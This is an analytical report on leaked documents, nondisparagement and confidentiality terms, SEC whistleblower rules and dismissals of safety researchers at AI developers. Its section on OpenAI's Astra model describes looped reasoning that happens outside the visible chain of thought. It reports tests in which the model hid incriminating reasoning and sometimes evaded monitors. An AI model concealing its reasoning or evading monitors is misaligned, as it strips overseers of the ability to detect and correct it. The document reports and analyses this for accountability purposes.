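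According to the Reuters report carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the chatbot rules, which contained passages allowing flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters sent it questions. Senator Markey's office's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* acknowledges that Meta later called their inclusion an error. "Error" could mean that the approvers overlooked a bad example or that they accepted it and Meta later regretted the decision. Comments on the document and its earlier versions could show which. In either case, Meta's internal review failed to remove the passages before Reuters asked about them.

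The document does not show how often chatbots had such conversations. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company prohibited them with minors but had enforced the ban inconsistently. This suggests that the problem went beyond the wording of the rules, though only chat records could show how far.

The leak shows that one of Meta's internal safety standards was much lower than the public would probably have assumed. It is not evidence that Meta broke its safety framework, because developers write those frameworks for catastrophic risks.

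### Dario Amodei's message about Gulf investment

On 20 July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message, which WIRED obtained, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital, and his view that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Amodei accepted that the investments would probably enrich "dictators". According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that he was "not thrilled" about this, but thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

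A year earlier, Anthropic had turned down Saudi money. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that Amodei had cited national security, and it calls the new plan a major reversal. The comparison is inexact, because the refusal concerned Saudi Arabia and the message named two other countries. Oladimeji also notes that Anthropic had already accepted money from Gulf-linked entities. Still, anyone who had taken the refusal as a sign that Anthropic would keep its distance from authoritarian governments in the region would have had to reconsider.

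In its reply, reproduced in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, Anthropic said it believed in sharing the benefits of AI and served the Middle East commercially. It did not say whether it had changed its position on Saudi Arabia. A company would be unlikely to answer a forgery by defending its business in the region, so there is little reason to doubt the message was genuine.

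Completeness matters more here because the quotations about dictators and difficult principles spread widely, while a limit on the plan attracted less attention. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted narrow, purely financial deals that would give investors little leverage over its technology. The message announced a plan and was not a contract or a board resolution, but the company did act on it. In September 2025 Anthropic listed the Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, among the investors in a $13 billion funding round.

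Anthropic had not publicly promised to refuse Gulf money, so the message does not show that the company broke a commitment. It is valuable as first-hand evidence of how the chief executive weighed a principle against the need to keep up with competitors. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the competitive pressure to his own staff, except perhaps to win their support.

### The report on Astra's design

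The third case is a leak of information, with no document that readers could examine. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with a technique that improved its performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". The report, quoted at length in *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributed this to "a person with knowledge of Astra's development". flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* objects that the report cited no document, architecture description or benchmark.

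The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. A language model normally passes text through a stack of layers of calculations before it writes the next piece of text. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people and automated monitors can read for signs of misbehaviour. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that a looped model runs text through some layers several times without writing anything between passes. More of the reasoning can therefore happen without appearing in the text. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses the same 22 layers twice and so works roughly like a model with 44.

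Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. The closest thing to a written version of that red line is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several competing developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper recommends more research on monitoring chains of thought. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), it also asked developers to evaluate and report how well they could monitor their models. These are recommendations, so signing the paper was not a promise to avoid looping.

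Pachocki replied within hours. In a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A model with as many layers as GPT-4 would reach that limit by running all of them twice, so this is a substantive reply to fears that the model could reason privately at great length. He did not deny in the post that Astra uses looping. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

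On 3 September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring. Its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra would actually get past a monitor.

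OpenAI therefore confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor but disputed the cause. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons: models now reason in more complex settings, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. None of these depends on looping. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher who had helped lead the 2025 paper, also thought the change came from greater intelligence rather than architecture. He was still an employee when he wrote that, but he had campaigned for monitorability and had little reason to excuse a design that damaged it.

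*Astra is hard to monitor* answers that the decline was too large to fit earlier trends, so something besides greater capability must have contributed. The best test would compare two otherwise similar models, one with looping and one without, but only OpenAI is likely to have results from such a comparison. "Confused" fairly describes some reactions to the story, but is less fair to The Information's own article, which warned that the limitation was not necessarily a significant issue with Astra.

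In the system card, OpenAI also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not say what the limit was. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that by November OpenAI had found the next version of Astra better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has crossed its limit, though an internal document that stated the limit would help.

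### Compilations and repeated sources

Two watchdog organisations, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files" in June 2025. Despite its name, the website mostly compiles public material, such as press reports, court filings and open letters, rather than newly leaked documents. It covers OpenAI's restructuring, safety and transparency, conflicts of interest, and Altman's integrity.

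A good compilation makes it easier to compare an old promise with later conduct, and its links let readers check the original wording. It can also reveal a sequence of events that no single article covered. But the compilers were looking for problems, so the number of entries is not a measure of how often OpenAI behaved well.

Counting the same source twice is a bigger risk. A compilation might list Sutskever's memo and Murati's deposition as separate evidence about the GPT-4 Turbo review, even though the memo relied on Murati.

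News coverage has the same problem. After the Astra story broke, PULSE's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), an automated page that tracks how fast news spreads, counted eight articles from seven "distinct sources", which were publishers. If the other six publishers were commenting on The Information's story, the evidence was still what one unnamed person had told one newsroom.

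News reports can also attribute a statement to the wrong person. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that Astra's reported design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) attributes this judgement to Pachocki, perhaps because both men were chief scientists. The error makes an outside critic's warning look like an admission by OpenAI.

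### Arguments for and against leaking

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep documents secret. Competitors can copy a design without paying for the research behind it, and in Astra's case copying could also make AI less safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, warned Pachocki that others might take looping further even if OpenAI did not. This could happen sooner if competitors learned from a leak that looping works in a leading model. Nanbeige had published a design that used looping, so the new information was that OpenAI had found it worth using.

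Secrecy also protects against hostile governments. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that after a breach, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. But the public did not know the details of the breach until journalists reported them, which complicates the argument for secrecy.

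In early 2026 another Amodei memo leaked, in which he called OpenAI's staff "gullible" during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political* (Wingfield, Woo et al.) reports that the memo derailed talks between the two sides. Amodei apologised and retracted some of what he had written, according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026). The memo was authentic but poor evidence of his considered view. Leaks can also make leaders less candid. An executive who expects every message to leak may put less in writing, which would leave investigators with fewer records.

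Fear of leaks also limits cooperation on safety. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that when Anthropic gave staff from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, it excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. An auditor would need to examine architecture to settle the dispute over Astra. Korbak, one of three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after a leak inquiry, said colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside safety groups. All three deny sharing confidential information.

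The main argument for using leaked documents is that outsiders cannot check some commitments without them. Leaked copies of OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, let anyone read terms that departing staff could not easily discuss. Willison understands why Meta kept its chatbot rules confidential, but considers such rulebooks some of the best documentation of what to expect from these systems. He wants AI developers to be more open about these decisions, which would remove much of the need for leaks.

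In response to the Astra dispute, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI, called for laws that would let independent experts examine a developer's design decisions and report their candid views to the government and the public. He compared arguing about Astra on social media to arguing about a company's finances without audited accounts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, agreed that such audits were desperately needed but thought ill-informed public argument would continue until they existed.

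Leaking is easier to justify when a document would help the public much more than it would help competitors. The leak of Meta's rules meets that test well, because the rules revealed little about how to build a better model and Meta removed the worst passages after a reporter asked about them. The Astra leak is harder to judge, because it disclosed part of a design and OpenAI published its own monitoring results two days later. This kind of information can also reach a regulator without a leak. The Next Web reports that the European Union's code of practice turns the monitorability evaluation proposed in 2025 into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The office could then question OpenAI about its undisclosed limit without publishing Astra's design, though the public would still depend on the office to report what it found.

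## Nondisparagement clauses, confidentiality terms and equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Such a nondisparagement clause forbids even criticism based on public facts, whereas a confidentiality agreement forbids only disclosing non-public information. Both can keep an insider quiet, so to interpret former employees' silence, a reader needs to know what they signed and what they stood to lose by speaking.

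### How OpenAI's exit terms worked

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Five days later Vox, the news site she wrote for, published key documents. For a departing employee with equity, the process went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI sent a general release, an agreement in which the employee gave up legal claims against the company. An accompanying letter said that anyone with vested units, OpenAI's share-like form of equity, had to sign within 60 days to keep them.
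2. The papers could expire much sooner. In two cases they lapsed after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who asked for two more weeks, heard that not signing "could impact your equity".
3. By signing, the employee promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life.
4. The employee also promised to keep the agreement secret. Even admitting that it existed would break it.
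5. An employee who signed and later broke the agreement could still lose the equity, and would be liable for any damages OpenAI suffered.
6. If someone held out, OpenAI could threaten to stop them selling. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then sent new papers saying that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn shares into cash.

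In *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, employment lawyer Shen (2024) writes that nondisparagement clauses have been standard in separation agreements for years. Normally, an employer pays for the promise with severance money that the employee has not yet earned, and an employee who wants to stay free to speak can turn it down. OpenAI offered departing employees only the vested equity they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

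OpenAI's power over the equity came from the incorporation documents of the company that held the equity. Under these documents, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and it had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from 30 May 2024, dates the nondisparagement promise to at least 2017. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI that year said the exit agreement then contained no threat to equity, because OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit and had none to give.

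A court probably would not have enforced all of this. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to lead research at METR, signed the release. She wrote in the comments that, according to later legal advice, the agreement was probably unenforceable, and that she had always assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But a clause can discourage criticism even if it is never tested in court. Barnes also thought that having signed probably affected her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements.

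### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI. He refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that this was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

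Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", but was not yet sure what he would want to say. His refusal to sign is therefore good evidence that he took the matter seriously, but almost none for any particular allegation he made later. He took on no new obligations when he left, though the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still applied.

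Piper wrote that Kokotajlo had to surrender the money, while OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. These statements can be reconciled. Kokotajlo had good reason to think he was giving up his equity when he refused to sign, and OpenAI may not have carried out the threat. Its later assurance covered people who had not signed.

### OpenAI's reversal

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that he was to blame for it not being noticed sooner.

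The documents made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the threat, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Altman's signature proves that he approved the terms but not that he knew about this clause, since executives do sign long documents without reading all of them. Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge. Kwon apologised in a statement for the distress and said the company was working to fix the problem, but he did not answer the question.

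Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former employee who was by then a researcher at Anthropic, declared in the amicus brief of April 2025 that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement". Markov could say first-hand what Altman told staff, but showing that it was a lie would also require evidence of what Altman knew. The best place to look would be messages between Altman and the people who drafted the terms.

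Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company sent former employees a memo. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", and not to enforce nondisparagement or nonsolicitation terms (the latter forbid recruiting former colleagues). OpenAI also removed nondisparagement terms from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

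Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI kept the clause where it was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

Former employees compared their emails and found different wording. Some reported that OpenAI was releasing them from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms. Others quoted a message saying that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because an intention can change. Barnes pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

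The commenter from 2017 wanted to announce his release but realised that the secrecy clause still barred him from acknowledging the obligation he had been released from. He asked OpenAI for permission and got it. Others may have stayed quiet for the same reason.

By the end of May, only five people had publicly reported being released from their nondisparagement agreements, while *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 might have signed one. The estimate was based on a list of former staff, not on the agreements themselves, and several people on the list wrote in to say they had never signed, so the true number is uncertain. The post asked everyone who was free to speak to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more noticeable. It borrowed the idea from "warrant canaries", notices that a company has received no secret government demand for data,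 which the company removes if one arrives. However, some people who stay silent may be free to speak but busy or averse to publicity.

OpenAI was slower to give up control over share sales. When asked whether the company would exclude former staff who did not sign, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The spokesperson did not mention people who refused to sign or who criticised the company, although the concern was about them. In December, Goldman (2024) reported that roughly 400 current and former employees were due to receive multimillion-dollar payouts by selling shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank. Only "certain" former staff were eligible, and the total does not show whether any critics were excluded.

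### Exit terms at other developers

Anthropic also used nondisparagement clauses, though with much less money at stake. In a 2024 statement on LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that using them routinely conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

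Oliver Habryka disputed the last part, replying to McCandlish that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade employees to mention the clause. McCandlish, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, then said he was not claiming that Anthropic had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement. He said people could now talk about having signed one, whatever the agreement said, but Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements.

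Anthropic therefore let people reveal that a clause existed before it had clearly released all of them from it. Its critics deserve some credit for the clearer answer, since the first statement had made secrecy sound like a drafting problem. An employee who turned down one of these agreements would probably have lost some severance pay, far less than Kokotajlo expected to lose, so silence from a former Anthropic employee of that period is somewhat better evidence than silence from OpenAI's former staff.

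Less is publicly known about the terms at other large developers. One former OpenAI employee wrote in the canaries discussion that his only such duty to Alphabet, Google's parent company, was a "more normal and time-bounded" nonsolicitation clause. His contract may differ from what Google DeepMind asks of other staff. Alex Turner has publicly described how Google handled his objections to its Pentagon deal, so any agreement he signed did not prevent him from discussing it.

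A company can enforce a nondisparagement clause years after an employee signs it, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. She had signed a severance agreement containing such a clause in 2017. When her critical memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025, Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator that barred her from promoting it. The order dealt with her contract and did not decide whether the book was true. She testified about the company before a Senate subcommittee in April. Her allegations were mostly about Facebook's executives and its dealings with China, not about how Meta tests AI models, but the case is relevant to AI researchers who have signed similar clauses.

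The better-documented disputes at xAI concern trade secrets. In August 2025 the company sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material about Grok. The suit provides little evidence about whether xAI restricts criticism by former employees.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

The Washington Post (2024) obtained a seven-page letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that referred to a formal complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers. They alleged that the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who reported concerns to federal regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* dates the letter to 1 July 2024 and describes it as written on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers,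 so the complaint might have come from a single person.

SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording alone can break the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, though the SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made staff give up rewards for reporting to the SEC. Being privately held therefore did not exempt OpenAI from the rule.

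The whistleblowers said that OpenAI's agreements included the same condition on rewards and required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Anyone with a copy of the contracts could check both claims. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and pointed to the changes it had made in May. A separate policy might reassure staff who had read it, but an employee with a strict contract could reasonably be unsure which applied.

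According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), the letter asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and review what OpenAI was doing to fix them. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without announcing it, so a lack of public news about a complaint does not show that the company did nothing wrong. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its staff agreements that August and told Altman he was concerned that they might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators".

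The rule protects only reports about securities law. Suppose an employee knows that OpenAI shortened a safety test. The employee may have a securities matter to report if the company told investors that it had run the full test, but the rule may not protect the employee if the company told them nothing.

### The limits that remained in 2026

OpenAI's reversal mainly freed former staff to give opinions based on public facts. Barnes pointed out in her comment that the confidentiality agreement still covers criticism based on something an employee saw inside a company.

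Barnes listed two other reasons why researchers hold back criticism. AI companies can punish critics informally, for example by collaborating with them less or making life harder for their colleagues. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. OpenAI could change its exit paperwork without affecting either reason.

The legitimate reasons for keeping documents secret also justify confidentiality agreements, which protect research, customers' data and details of security flaws. Nondisparagement clauses are harder to defend, but they can help both sides end a dispute. A former employee can give a one-sided account of a dismissal, and the company cannot answer it without revealing personal information. If the company offers extra severance in return for silence, the employee can refuse it.

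In the discussion of Kokotajlo's decision, the researcher Buck Shlegeris called confidentiality agreements entirely reasonable. He had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a visit to give a talk. As he understood them, they did not stop him from sharing what he learned in other ways. Habryka replied that full-time staff seemed to have signed much broader terms, and that people who are unsure what they may share tend to share almost nothing.

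Trade-secret law applies even to former employees who signed nothing on leaving. Federal law protects a worker who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not one who posts the secret online. A contract that requires private arbitration can also limit public evidence, because the company and the former employee may argue over a safety complaint without producing the public filings and testimony that Musk's lawsuit did.

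Equity still matters too, though its influence depends on whether the employee owns it yet and can sell it.

| State of the equity | What the holder stands to lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet vested | All of it on leaving, with or without criticism | Jacob Coxon at Anthropic |
| Vested, in a private company | Its value if the price falls, and possibly the chance to sell | Daniel Kokotajlo and Andrew Ho at OpenAI |
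| Vested, in a listed company | Its value if the price falls, though the holder can usually sell first | Former Google researchers |
| Sold | Nothing more | Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI |

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Barnes sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have done so sooner, but OpenAI offered few chances to sell and did not let her donate the shares or give them away.

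Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that Ho held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period, called a lockup, had ended. He still said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell when they could. His criticism was about money, not safety, but it could have lowered the value of his own shares. A company has little power over a particular critic if the lockup ends on a fixed date for everyone, but much more if it can decide who may join a tender offer.

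Barnes also endorsed an idea from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, that would leave most confidentiality terms unchanged. A company would mark certain public statements as open to challenge, and employees could publicly and anonymously attach caveats or contradictions to them. She thought this would suit promises to pause development at a given level of capability. An employee could then report, without leaking how the model works, that a promised safeguard was not in place. The company would still have to convince staff that it could not trace the comments and would not delete them.

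### What silence proves

Former employees' silence is evidence that nothing went wrong only to the extent that they would have spoken up if something had. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much contracts can weaken that evidence.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has breached a commitment. If it has, twenty people know, and each has a 5 percent chance of speaking publicly. The chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

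0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Of 1,000 developers in this position, about 200 would have breached a commitment, and in 72 of those cases nobody would speak. The other 800 would have kept their commitments, and nobody would accuse them. An outsider would therefore hear nothing about 872 developers, of which 72, or about 8 percent, would be in breach. Silence is thus substantially reassuring, since it lowers the probability of a breach from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

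If contracts reduce each person's chance of speaking to 0.5 percent, the chance that everyone stays quiet rises to about 90 percent. Silence should then lower an outsider's estimate of the probability of a breach only from 20 percent to about 18 percent.

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently and that nobody makes a false report. The first assumption matters a lot, because colleagues talk, often share a lawyer or manager, and may all wait for somebody else to go first. The table shows how the result changes when decisions aren't independent or when a different number of people know.

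| Who knows, and how they decide | Chance that nobody speaks after a breach | Probability of a breach, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty people, 5% each, independently | 36% | 8% |
| Twenty people, 0.5% each, independently | 90% | 18% |
| Three people, 5% each, independently | 86% | 18% |
| Twenty people who all follow one colleague, 5% | 95% | 19% |

False reports make less difference here. If 5 percent of innocent developers also faced an accusation, silence in the first case would leave the probability of a breach at about 9 percent instead of 8. False reports would matter much more to someone judging an accusation, because the simple version treats every report as true.

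A breach known to three people who are free to speak is about as likely to stay hidden as one known to twenty people under restrictive contracts. Few people see a Safety Advisory Group recommendation or know why a chief executive rejected it, so silence about such decisions would be weak evidence that a company kept its commitments, even if nobody had signed a restrictive contract. Silence is better evidence when the commitment was to run a test that involved a large team.

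Contracts also do not silence everyone. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture on 17 May 2024, before the company had released anyone from its exit terms. The right-to-warn letter appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing people, which suggests the terms had been holding some of them back, though the signatories may have planned the letter earlier. The release probably had much less effect on whether former employees would disclose confidential information, so their silence about such information after May 2024 should reassure an outsider only a little more than it did before.

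## Dismissals and legal protection for those who report

Employees who talk to outsiders about safety can lose their jobs as well as their equity. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers believe the company punished them for their safety work. Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute. The law protects only some of the people who could face the same situation.

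### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

All three worked on sensitive parts of OpenAI's safety research. Korbak was METR's technical contact during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, was trying to get competing developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

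The dismissals followed OpenAI's inquiry into who had told The Information about Astra's design. Hindustan Times reports that in September the company's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR had contracted Greenblatt, an outside researcher, to help read the logs of the attack. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

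Each researcher reports being given a different reason for being fired. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he was given no details and nothing in writing. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

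On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies in which they deny being the source of the leak. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work on limiting designs that are hard to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody had raised it with them. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

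OpenAI replied the next day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that they forgave mistakes made in good faith. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but disclosed no specifics.

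| Issue | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | What would help decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR and Greenblatt | It was part of their jobs, and they shared nothing confidential | They broke clear policies; it had not approved Signal, though this was not the only reason | The policies in force that summer, surviving messages, and how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal |
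| Balesni's proposal on monitoring | He had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | No specific public answer | The version he sent and the message giving permission |
| The executive's email | Wang had asked IT to end her access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem | The mailbox log, her requests to IT and her report to the executive |
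| The further breach | They know of none | It was significant and went beyond the letter | The investigation's findings and notes from the exit meetings |

Both sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Korbak had an official role in the METR inquiry, and he does not deny using Signal. OpenAI does not deny that Wang once had permission to use the mailbox. They mainly dispute whether the researchers broke rules they could reasonably have known about, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct.

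The disappearing messages make this harder to settle. Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. But if the deleted messages contained nothing secret, the researchers lost some of their best evidence.

There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 of its employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, and the company did not dismiss them all. In a post quoted by thezvi, Korbak had said he was "very happy" to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. This makes it less likely that the three lost their jobs for public criticism alone. OpenAI may still have treated them more harshly because they had pressed for outside access and worked closely with the people who might get it.

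The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the cooperation continued. On 22 October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research staff worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had limited what METR could share by redacting some of the findings.

Balesni had called the dismissals pretextual. After the Wall Street Journal published its longer account in late October, he wrote that part of him wished the dismissals had come from a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. He still seemed to be guessing at the company's motive. By early December, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals, and OpenAI does not appear to have explained the further breach.

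### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had earlier warned the board that the company's security was too weak.

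Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had removed sensitive material from the document, and that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it had fired him rather than warning him because of his security memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

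If Aschenbrenner's account of what OpenAI told him is accurate, his dismissal could have been retaliation even if he broke a rule by sharing the document. The document would show how serious any leak was, but notes of the meeting would be better evidence of why OpenAI dismissed him rather than choosing a lighter penalty.

In the second case, which involved no leak, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting that would allow erotic content for adults. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had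 raised.

An outsider cannot check that denial without the complaint, the investigator's notes and probably the colleague's account, all of which a company has good reason to keep private. Records of when he complained would also help, because a pretext is less likely if he complained before she raised her objections. A complaint made just afterwards would deserve a closer look.

### Why retaliation and discipline look alike

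A dismissal soon after an objection is weak evidence of retaliation when the employee's job is to raise concerns. If a safety researcher objects to something every month, any dismissal will come within a month of an objection, whatever its cause. The timing is stronger evidence when the employee rarely objected, or when a manager who had praised their work suddenly began to criticise it.

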